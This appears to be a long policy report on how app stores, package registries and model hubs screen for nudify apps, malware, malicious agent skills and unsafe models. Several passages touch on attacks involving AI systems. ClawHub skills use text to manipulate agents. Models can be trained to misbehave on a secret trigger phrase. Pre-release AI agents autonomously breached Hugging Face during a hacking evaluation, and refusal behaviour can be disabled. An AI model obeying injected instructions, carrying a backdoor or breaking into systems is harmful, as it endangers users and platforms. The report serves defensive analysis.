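Many of the apps looked harmless on their store pages. RemakeFace, for example, offered to make "funny memes" with the faces of friends or celebrities. A reviewer who followed that suggestion and swapped the faces of two clothed people would have seen an ordinary photo app. The same function would also put a face on a naked body, but only if someone supplied a nude picture.

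Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested this more systematically. They collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap", then excluded those that did not work or did not let users supply both the face and the body, leaving 155. They tried four pairs of AI-generated pictures on each app, showing men and women with light and dark skin, because software that detects nudity can be less reliable for some groups. They paid for subscriptions where necessary. No developer described their app as a nudify app, but 80 percent of the tested apps on Apple's store and 59 percent of those on Google Play completed the nude swaps without restriction.

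Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports 109 unsafe apps and 16 that refused only some attempts. The other 30 blocked all the nude swaps, so developers can evidently build a filter that stops at least those users who don't try to get around it. A store could add the same four swaps to its own review of any face-swap app. Reviewers could then reject an app until it had a working filter, without having to guess the developer's intentions.

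Such a test would not catch an app that changes after approval. Most AI apps send the user's photograph to a server, which runs the model and returns the result. The developer can replace that model, or switch off its filter, without sending Apple or Google a new version of the app. Apple forbids apps to download code that changes their features, but the code on the phone can stay the same when the developer makes these changes.

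Sometimes the developer does not control the model either. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found an app called Uncensored AI that passed users' requests to Grok, xAI's model, and produced a topless picture of a clothed woman. The developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content, and he tightened the settings.

In November 2026 WIRED described a network of apps that seems to have been designed to deceive reviewers. The apps claimed to offer language lessons or workout coaching. After each download, the app sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which used them to select either the innocent version or an explicit one. According to the researcher who analysed the code, whom Tsai quotes from the article, one apparent trigger for the explicit version was arriving through an advert on Meta's platforms, so a reviewer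 who opened the app directly might see only the innocent version.

The network had published apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reports that the network included more than 400 apps and websites, and that researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps.

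Tsai, who develops Mac software, concludes that Apple's reviewers cannot prevent this kind of bait-and-switch and can only police it afterwards. Apple's figures partly support him. It rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features in 2025, but it also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after passing review in order to commit financial fraud. A store could catch more of these apps by having testers use ordinary phones and follow the developers' own adverts, as customers do.

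### How far a store can rely on developers

Both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their apps, but the same app can be rated differently on each. In January, RemakeFace was rated for all ages on Google Play and for 17 and over on Apple's store, while DreamFace was rated 13 and over on Google Play and 9 and over on Apple's store. Parents who set a phone to block adult apps depend on these ratings, and 31 of the nudify apps in the April investigation were rated suitable for minors. Google points out that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on its store.

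Privacy labels have the same weakness. Since late 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their answers on the store page. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined iPhone apps whose developers had declared that the apps collected no data. About 80 percent contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that reports on users to another company. An app may contain such code without using it, but more than two-thirds of the apps contacted a known tracking domain as soon as the researchers opened them.

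Not all of these developers were lying. Someone who builds an app from other companies' code may not know what data that code sends, just as Matsushita apparently did not know what images Grok would generate.

Terms of service are also poor evidence. Daffalla and colleagues found that most face-swap apps had no specific term against making sexual images of people. DreamFace's terms prohibited sexually explicit content, but the app produced it anyway. Contact details can be useless too, although Apple requires them to be accurate. Apple had advertised Movely, an app that would show a woman topless. When the Tech Transparency Project wrote to Movely's developer, the email bounced.

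A developer's statement is most useful to a store when it counts against the developer. If an app's store page advertises undressing people, staff can reject the app without testing it. If the page promises that the app blocks nudity, staff can test that specific claim and remove the app if it is false. But a store learns very little about the app if it accepts the promise without checking.

### Custom chatbots

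OpenAI opened a store for custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in January 2024. Builders need no programming skill. They write instructions for the chatbot and may add documents or connect it to an outside service. OpenAI said it would use automated and human review. Its rules prohibited, among other things, chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) used an automated tester to question 782 of these chatbots about romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and a language model to judge the answers. They found signs of rule-breaking in 58.7 percent of them. The rate for the whole store may well be lower, because violations were likely on these subjects. Popular chatbots did no better than obscure ones, so reviewing only the most popular ones would have missed many of the violations.

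Most of the violations came from the underlying model rather than from anything the builder added. A reviewer who read only the builder's instructions would therefore have missed many of the offending chatbots. OpenAI could fix such a fault in all of them at once by changing the model, which it runs on its own computers.

### Applying app review to models

The number of uploads alone does not prevent hubs from reviewing models in advance. Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day, roughly ten times the number of models Hugging Face has added daily in recent years. But Apple takes a commission on many apps, whereas a hub earns nothing from a free download. A model is also harder to inspect than an app, because an app has a limited number of screens and buttons, while a language model will respond to anything a user types.

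Weights are easier to review than apps in one respect, because a weights file cannot change after approval unless someone uploads a new version, which the hub can detect automatically. The server trick that WIRED described would therefore not work. However, a developer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and users can later alter the weights or combine them with an add-on that the hub never tested.

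Like a phone app, a Space may send prompts to a model on somebody else's server, and the owner of that server can replace the model at any time. A hub that approved Spaces before listing them would therefore have to keep testing them, from accounts that their developers could not recognise.

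## Scanning uploads for malicious code

Malicious code in a package attacks the computer of the programmer who installs it. Usually it gathers passwords and other secrets and sends them to the attacker. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) identifies 4,144 npm packages that did both. Model files and add-ons for AI agents can carry the same kind of code, so platforms that host any of these need a way to find it.

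### Why registries publish first

Anyone can publish a package on npm or PyPI for free, and programmers expect to be able to install it almost at once. This speed helps when a maintainer has to release a security fix, but it leaves little time for review, and free packages bring in no commission to pay reviewers. GitHub says npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, which is more submissions than Apple reviews. PyPI, which belongs to the non-profit Python Software Foundation, gets 700 to 800 new projects a day.

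Both registries therefore published packages first and looked for malware afterwards. In July 2026, npm announced that it would scan packages before anyone could install them. PyPI rejects malformed files and flags names that imitate popular packages, but it still relies mainly on reports after publication.

A malicious package spreads quickly because many projects automatically install the newest version rather than a fixed one. In March 2026 attackers put code that steals credentials into LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in that time, so nearly half of the installations must have fetched the newest version automatically. Projects that had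 recorded an exact earlier version in a lock file kept installing that one.

### Shai-Hulud and the attacks of 2026

In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. According to the internet company Akamai, it stole npm tokens, stored credentials that let software publish a package without its owner logging in. The worm used each token to publish infected versions of the owner's other packages, and anyone who installed those could have their own tokens stolen.

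GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that showed traces of the worm. A second wave came in November. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that the two waves compromised more than 1,000 npm packages and that the wider campaign exposed 25,000 GitHub repositories.

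The table shows the main attacks of 2026. Its npm figures come from Cisco Talos, Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026), Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026), and Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026).

| Attack | Scale | Response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (PyPI), March | 1 package, over 119,000 malicious downloads | Quarantined after 2 hours 32 minutes |
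| Telnyx (PyPI), March | 1 package | Quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios (npm), 31 March | 1 package, 2 malicious versions | Available for about 3 hours |
| TanStack and others (npm), 11 May | 169 packages; the first 84 versions appeared within 6 minutes | Public warning after about 20 minutes |
| @antv (npm), May | 639 malicious versions in an hour | Halted "swiftly"; no time given |
| ChainDrop (npm), 4 August | 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under 4 hours | Still spreading at the time of the count |

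Headlines about these attacks often give a package's usual number of downloads, which is not the number of victims. axios has as many as 100 million downloads a week, but the attackers' versions were available for only three hours. The two billion figure in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) is the sum of the usual installs of all the affected packages. Counts of affected packages also differ, from Microsoft's "more than 400" to Likhith's 444, partly because people were counting while the worm was still spreading.

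### How long malicious packages stay up

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed up for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted longer than two and a half days.

These were mostly popular packages, where users and researchers soon notice something wrong. An obscure package can survive for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and had 37,100 downloads while it was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that eight npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023 had 40,000 downloads. LiteLLM's malicious versions had about three times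 as many in an afternoon. To measure how well it protects users, a registry should therefore count both the downloads and the hours before a malicious package is removed.

In 2025 PyPI handled 66 percent of its malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day, and the slowest cases took four days, according to PyPI (2025). These figures exclude the time before someone reports the malware. In the LiteLLM case, that time was 1 hour and 19 minutes, more than half of the total time.

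PyPI depends heavily on outsiders to find malware. Thirteen people used its "Report project as malware" button to report LiteLLM. Administrators can quarantine a reported project, which prevents installation while they investigate and is easy to reverse if the report was wrong. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically. An automatic quarantine stopped the malicious release of Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, but it came almost two hours after the first report, compared with 72 minutes for LiteLLM.

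### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner that wrongly flagged 1 percent of npm's daily uploads would hold up hundreds of legitimate releases. GitHub gave this as its reason for having a person confirm each detection before npm acted.

Researchers have built scanners that raise far fewer false alarms. The *MalGuard* (2025) scanner checked 64,348 PyPI packages uploaded over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The other 31 were mostly test packages, and the rest were pranks. That is about one false alarm for every 2,000 harmless packages. At the same rate, npm would get about 15 a day, few enough for a small team to check. The *One Detector Fits All* (2025) scanner examined 91,949 packages in 37 days. Each day it found two or three malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. Neither trial shows how much malware the scanner missed, because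 nobody inspected the packages it didn't flag.

GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) introduced a malware scan that typically delays a new package by about five minutes, or by 15 or more at busy times. npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. Developers may be able to appeal a block. If a security tool resembles malware, its developer must declare this and include a file explaining the tool's legitimate use. Later versions must keep the declaration.

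In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change because malware that nobody can install does no damage. But it complains that npm has published neither a catch rate nor an error rate, and that only honest authors will fill in the declaration. It also doubts that people can review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes, so npm has probably automated the decision to block.

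In September 2026, the new scan failed to catch four packages that contained the same worm file as the @antv attack in May, Woollacott reports. A registry can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file, and security companies had published this file's hash months earlier.

### Logins, verified builds and waiting periods

Scanning matters less if attackers cannot publish. PyPI has required two-factor login since the start of 2024, so a stolen password alone is not enough to publish. GitHub says it now blocks npm's most important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The attacker who took over the axios account had changed its email address, so this rule might have stopped the attack if it had existed in March.

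Two-factor login does not protect a token, which lets software publish without a person present. Trusted publishing replaces long-lived tokens with credentials that expire quickly. The maintainer registers a build process, such as one on GitHub, and the registry accepts releases from it. The build can also produce an attestation, a signed record of where the release came from. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and 17 percent of that year's uploads had an attestation.

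An attestation shows which process built a package, but the code can still be malicious. In the ChainDrop attack, attackers who already controlled a maintainer's GitHub account added their code to the project, and its normal build published it with a valid signature. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that had gone through each project's own trusted publisher. Missing signatures are also an uncertain warning sign, because only 17.5 percent of the attacked packages he examined had any such evidence before the attack.

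npm now lets maintainers require a person to approve each release with a second factor, an option described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). This would stop an attacker who controls only the build, but each project has to switch it on.

Users can also set a cooldown, which makes their installation software ignore any release younger than a chosen age and gives researchers time to find malware. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, and a seven-day one would have kept out 40. However, cooldowns may delay urgent security fixes. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default but proposes security updates immediately.

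*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4 percent of the malicious PyPI packages it analysed attacked during installation, before the programmer had used them. Version 12 of npm's installer disables installation scripts by default and runs them only if the user approves. Some popular packages need such scripts, so users will have to approve a few.

### Deletion and leftover copies

After the left-pad incident of 2016, npm restricted when authors can delete packages that others depend on. Under its current rules, an author can withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. npm staff can still remove malware at any time.

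Systems that keep packages available also preserve malicious ones. The programming language Go has a central proxy that stores copies of modules, its name for packages, so that a module can remain available after its original repository is gone. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) identified 2,289 malicious module versions there. After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub took down 684 repositories and the Go team dealt with 1,377 versions in the proxy. PyPI has a similar problem with mirrors, which are copies of the registry kept by other organisations. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors. A registry that removes malware therefore needs to tell its mirrors' operators, who need to remove their copies too.

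### Model files that run code

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the files that store them can also contain code. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include commands that run when the file is loaded. Loading a malicious file can therefore compromise a computer before anyone prompts the model.

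Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file begins with an index that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The program that opens the file copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. A model's page can still offer Python scripts alongside the weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library requires users' permission before running them.

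Kellas and colleagues reported in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, an older format. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has restricted what a pickle file can do by default since January 2025, but people with older versions do not have this protection.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with antivirus software. It also lists the functions that a pickle file calls, highlights suspicious ones, and searches for passwords that uploaders left in their files by mistake. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scans, and since October 2025 the hub has compared files with VirusTotal's database of known malware. When a scan flags a file, the hub usually warns users on the model's page but still lets them download it.

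The number of warnings is a poor guide to the number of attacks. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on the hub and found "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4 percent. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) monitored more than 705,000 models and identified 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. The studies differed in method and date, but most of the gap probably comes from files that could run something dangerous but don't. JFrog said in 2025 that its scanner, which analyses what the embedded code does, eliminated more than 96 percent of the false alarms from other scanners on the hub. Programmers who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

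Scanners also miss malicious files, as researchers have repeatedly shown by getting such files past them. Converting a model to safetensors protects better because the hub no longer has to judge whether embedded code is harmful. A hub could require the format for new uploads of ordinary weights and manually review only models that need another format. But safetensors does not protect against a model that gives dangerous answers, which only testing the model's behaviour can reveal.

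### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a malicious dataset. The hub's servers process datasets automatically, and this one exploited two flaws to run code on a server. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire attack. The logs recorded more than 17,000 events.

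OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own pre-release models had caused the breach during an evaluation of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI also contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published later that month, according to Fortune (2026).

The intruders reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It fixed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens.

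The breach could have been much worse. Someone who can change files on a hub's servers might replace a popular model with a malicious copy, and everyone who downloaded it would believe it came from the original developer. Scanning new uploads might not reveal the change. Developers can guard against this by signing their files with keys that the hub does not hold, if users' software checks the signatures. The hub also needs to isolate the machines that open uploaded files, because inspecting a malicious file can itself be dangerous.

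### Skills for AI agents

In early 2026 malware spread to a new kind of marketplace, ClawHub, where users of OpenClaw share "skills". OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer and can read files, send messages and use other programs. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. At first, publishing one required little more than a GitHub account.

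In early February the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12 percent), 335 of which it linked to a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, with instructions to install an extra program that stole users' passwords. Days later another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second site and confirmed 76 malicious payloads (2 percent). Snyk also found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of the skills, but that figure includes careless work by honest developers. The two companies' malware rates differ partly because they counted differently, so neither is a reliable rate for skills in general.

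Skills are harder to scan than packages because an attack can consist of plain English, which antivirus software was not designed to judge. An agent that reads a skill may follow its instructions, using whatever access to files and accounts the user has given it. Snyk found that 91 percent of the malicious skills combined harmful code with text intended to manipulate the agent.

OpenClaw responded on 7 February by having VirusTotal scan every skill and use a language model to summarise what the skill does. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal judges malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans the catalogue daily. The developers acknowledged that a carefully worded instruction could still get past the scan.

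### Why this check is easy to delegate

Scanning for malicious code is the easiest check for society to leave to a distribution platform. If a package that claims to format dates sends the user's passwords to a stranger, an expert can find the lines responsible and show them to anyone who doubts it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reported 219 malicious packages to PyPI's maintainers, who confirmed all of them. Moderators would have much more trouble agreeing about an uncensored model, which may behave exactly as described on its page.

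Victims of malicious code also have reason to help the platform remove it. A programmer whose passwords were stolen by a package will report it and will not look for another copy. By contrast, people who download a nudify app or an uncensored model generally want what it does, and anyone they harm with it may never learn where the tool came from.

Some packages are hard to classify. Security researchers publish harmless packages to show that a company's systems would install code from a stranger, and OpenSourceMalware points out that GitHub has not said whether these count as legitimate security tools. But such cases are a small part of what registries remove.

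Registries already want to remove malware, so funding staff might change more than a legal duty would. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports the posts of the two PyPI security specialists who worked on the LiteLLM attack. npm has Microsoft's far greater resources behind it, yet OpenSourceMalware says npm still hosts thousands of packages that researchers have reported as malicious.

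## Testing what hosted models will do

A weights file can pass every malware scan and still hold a model that undresses people in photographs. To find such a model, a hub's staff can read its description or run test prompts and check the results. If the model runs in a Space, they can also filter visitors' inputs and the model's outputs.

A hub can read a model's description and run test prompts on the model even if the hub only stores the file, because it can load the file onto its own machines. It cannot filter what people do with a model they have downloaded.

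Reading descriptions has the same weakness as the advertising test, since it finds only what uploaders choose to write. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes Hugging Face pages that rank undressing services by cost and by how well they preserve the victim's face, and a simple search would find those pages. But when the same researchers tested image-editing models on the hub, most of the models that undressed people had ordinary descriptions, according to WIRED. Descriptions also leave out safeguards. Kamachee and Casper (2025) found that developers of open video generators rarely report what they have done to reduce the risk of sexual deepfakes.

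Test prompts give better evidence but take more money and work. The largest models need several expensive processors, and testers must combine an add-on with a suitable image model before it does anything. Some tests would also be unlawful, such as prompting a model for child abuse images to check whether it was trained on them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for traces of such training in the model's weights and internal calculations, without generating any images. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in controlled experiments.

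### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

Bouchaud and Semenzin work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. Their audit, published in July 2026, had three parts.

The first was a review of code. On 25 June the group collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI, up to 100 from each. It had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produced images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. About 15 Spaces, or 3 percent, contained code to check the output, and none checked the visitor's prompt or picture. Most of these 15 used a safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular image model. If the checker detects an explicit image, the Space shows an error message instead.

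A Space without such code could still be safe if its model refused to make the image, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked once, in six plain words, for a topless version. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

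Finally, to learn what visitors ask for, the group opened decoy image-editing Spaces, which it did not advertise as sexual, and logged what people submitted. Visitors received only an error message. In a week the decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's AI model Gemma 4 classified the submissions.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of submissions | 789 |
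| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of requests | 39 or fewer |

Women were the targets of 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Requests targeting minors made up about 5 percent of all submissions, although AI Forensics later put the figure at up to 4.5 percent.

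### How far the audit's figures reach

AI Forensics checked some of Gemma's classifications by hand but did not publish how often they were wrong. Errors matter most for the figure on minors, because Gemma had to judge age from a photograph or a short text, and a few dozen mistakes would change the result a great deal. The code review could also miss filters, because a Space may send its prompts to another company's server, which could filter them there.

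The most-liked Spaces and top-ranked models were sensible choices because most visitors see them. However, none of the samples was random, so the results do not give a rate for the whole hub. The group also left out private and gated Spaces.

The 73 percent figure counts submissions rather than people. To protect visitors' privacy, the decoys recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so someone who got an error message and reworded the request four times would count as five submissions. People whom ChatGPT has just refused also have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space than people who want to remove a background. Bouchaud and Semenzin call their figure a lower bound because they did not market the decoys as sexual. It may well be lower than the share at a Space that advertises undressing, but it could be higher than the share at ordinary image editors. The researchers also could not tell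 how many of the submitted pictures showed real people.

The result for the nine models depends much less on interpretation. Anybody with a browser could have repeated the test, including Hugging Face.

### The dispute over filtering

Hugging Face has reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. It also acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could "easily filter" a system's inputs and outputs.

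Each Space is a program written by its owner, so one may send the prompt as plain text, while another may combine it with other data or pass it to an outside server. A single filter for all Spaces would not always find the prompt.

AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes two checks on a photograph that the Space has edited. Face-recognition software compares it with the original to check that it still shows the same person, and a second program looks for nudity or other sexual content. If both checks are positive, the Space can make sexual images of the person in the photograph. The face check is needed because an explicit picture of an invented person is not NCII.

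The prototype can operate many Spaces without a human because their owners built them with Gradio, free software for making AI demonstrations. Gradio gives nearly every app a standard interface that other programs can use. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending on the hub, 83 percent used Gradio. The prototype found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people, but AI Forensics has not published error rates or the number of Spaces it tested.

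The prototype's developers acknowledge several limitations. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a nudity detector may miss a degrading picture of a clothed woman. The method also misses Spaces that make sexual images of celebrities from a name alone, since there is no original photograph to compare.

AI Forensics and Hugging Face were partly arguing about different things, because the prototype tests what a Space can do, while Hugging Face was talking about filtering everything that visitors do. Even if a hub cannot filter every Space, it could test the popular image editors each week and require owners to add a filter if their Space fails. Owners might try to recognise the tester and show it a harmless version, but the owners of most Spaces in the audit had not tried to hide anything.

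Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive two days after AI Forensics published its audit. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make NCII, and how many of those it had removed. She also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and which technical limits had prevented it. She set a deadline of 20 August 2026, but no reply appears to be public. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a French official also referred the audit to the European Commission.

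### Hugging Face's own prompt filter

Hugging Face has released small models that owners of Spaces can use to screen image-editing requests. The developers needed examples of abusive prompts to train the first version. Large open-weight models refused to write them, so the developers used a version of Grok, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*.

The page for the second version, Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02*, gives unusually detailed error rates. The developers tested the filter on 980 prompts, of which 70 sought NCII. At one setting, it caught 60 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 910. At a less sensitive setting, it caught 58 and wrongly flagged 2. When the developers disguised abusive prompts with odd spellings, foreign letters and similar tricks, the filter missed 30 percent of them at the first setting.

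The filter works only in English, but visitors to the decoys wrote in 33 languages. It also processes only the text of a request, so it cannot distinguish a photograph of the user from one of a classmate. The developers recommend using it to flag requests for human review rather than to block them automatically.

The share of the filter's flags that would be correct depends on how common abusive prompts are at a Space. At the decoys, about 60 percent of submissions were attempts to undress or sexualise somebody. If the filter worked as well there as in its test, about 99 percent of its flags would be correct. At a Space where only one prompt in 1,000 was abusive, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong, because the filter would have so many more harmless prompts to misjudge.

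### Screening three million models

The same arithmetic applies to tests of models. Suppose 1 percent of a hub's 3 million models violate a rule, and an automated test catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the models that comply. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a whole hub.

The test would catch 27,000 of the 30,000 violating models and miss the other 3,000. It would also flag 59,400 of the 2,970,000 harmless models. Reviewers would receive 86,400 flagged models, only 31 percent of which would be violating. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 14,400 hours, or about a year's work for eight people.

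A hub would have to do most of that work only once. If developers added 2,400 models a day, roughly Hugging Face's recent average, the test would flag about 69 of them. Two reviewers could check those in a working day.

The hub could also test only the models that people download. Longpre and colleagues' study of download records, described earlier, gives an idea of how much testing this would avoid. The table applies their proportions to a hub of 3 million models and assumes that the test and the share of violations stay the same.

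| | All models | Models with at least 200 downloads | The 2,875 leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3 million | Under 1.5 million | 2,875 |
| Models flagged | 86,400 | Under 43,200 | 83 |
| Violations among them | 27,000 | Under 13,500 | 26 |
| Hours of review | 14,400 | Under 7,200 | 14 |
| Share of all downloads covered | 100% | About 98% | Almost half |

Testing only the leading models would reduce the review from a year's work for eight people to two days' work for one person, but it would leave nearly all the violating models on the hub. A reasonable compromise might be to test each model when it reaches 200 downloads, or sooner if someone reports it.

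In all three columns, 31 percent of flags are correct regardless of the models' popularity, because the table assumes the same rate of violations throughout. A hub can raise that share by testing the kinds of model most likely to break the rule. If 10 percent of image-editing models broke it, for example, 83 percent of the flags among them would be correct.

A second automated test could also reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, reviewers would receive about 25,500 models instead of 86,400, and 95 percent of them would be violations. But the two tests together would miss 5,700 violating models, up from 3,000. The reduction in work would probably be smaller than this, because a harmless model that one test flags by mistake, perhaps one that draws classical nudes, is likely to be flagged by the other too.

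Testing requires computing time as well as human review. If loading and testing each model took five minutes, 3 million models would take 250,000 hours.

### Tracing copies and derivatives

A hub can save some of this effort by tracing how models are related. When it finds that a model violates a rule, it can look for copies and derivatives and test those next.

The easiest evidence to collect is what developers declare. A model's page on Hugging Face can name the base model it was made from, but *modelDNA* (2026) describes these records as "almost entirely on the honor system". Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand. Someone who re-uploads a banned model has a reason to leave the entry blank.

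File hashes are much harder to fake. A hub that keeps the hash of a removed model can block an exact copy as soon as somebody uploads it under a new name. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely, and so does fine-tuning the model, quantizing it or saving it in another format.

To check whether one model is an altered copy of another, the hub can use a program that lines up their matching parts and measures how closely the weights agree. Training normally begins with random numbers, so separately trained models have very different weights, even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes the original weights only slightly.

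*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested seven ways of detecting such relationships on small models of known ancestry. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a truly related pair above an unrelated one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Three methods that compare weights, including a simple measure of how closely the weights align, scored 1.0 both on tiny networks and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Another weight-based method fell from 1.0 on the tiny networks to 0.73 on GPT-2. IPGuard, which compares how models behave, scored 0.91.

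*Who Built This Model?* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding that two recent methods could not reliably distinguish models of independent origin from models in the same series. The papers probably disagree partly because they define relatedness differently. *Training Leaves Traces* counts two models as related only if one inherited the other's weights, while *Who Built This Model?* also considers shared data and training methods. A hub looking for altered copies of a banned file needs the narrower definition.

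Even a perfect score on a small benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on a hub with millions of models. For the tiny networks, the researchers compared each of two originals with only 26 other models. If a hub compared one banned model with 3 million unrelated ones, a method that wrongly matched one in 1,000 would link about 3,000 of them to the banned model. *modelDNA* is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed relative.

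Their system also reduces the work of large searches. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, about 1 to 2 percent of a typical file, and turns this sample into a fingerprint. It can also estimate the recipe of a merged model, made by averaging the weights of several others. This would help a hub find a banned model that someone had blended with a permitted one.

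Similarity alone does not show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, to solve once a hub knows that the models belong to the same family. The order matters because a hub should not remove a developer's harmless model just because it became the basis for a nudify tool. Upload dates help, but a developer may upload a model long after making it.

Sometimes the hub has no weights to compare, as when a Space passes prompts to an outside server. It can instead ask the model a set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. *Stemma* (2026) uses 40 questions for each source model and tests this method on derivatives of 14 models. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses 250 questions and treats similar answers as some evidence that models are related, but not as proof of a model's exact origin.

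None of these methods shows that a derivative is harmful. Someone may have fine-tuned an unrestricted model to translate legal documents, or added a safeguard that the original lacked. A hub should therefore test matching models first, and remove one without testing only if it is an exact copy of the original.

### What a passed test covers

Most safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but users can easily remove this behaviour from open-weight models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Disabling that part made models much more willing to answer. Anyone who downloads a model that passed a hub's test can therefore produce a version that would fail it.

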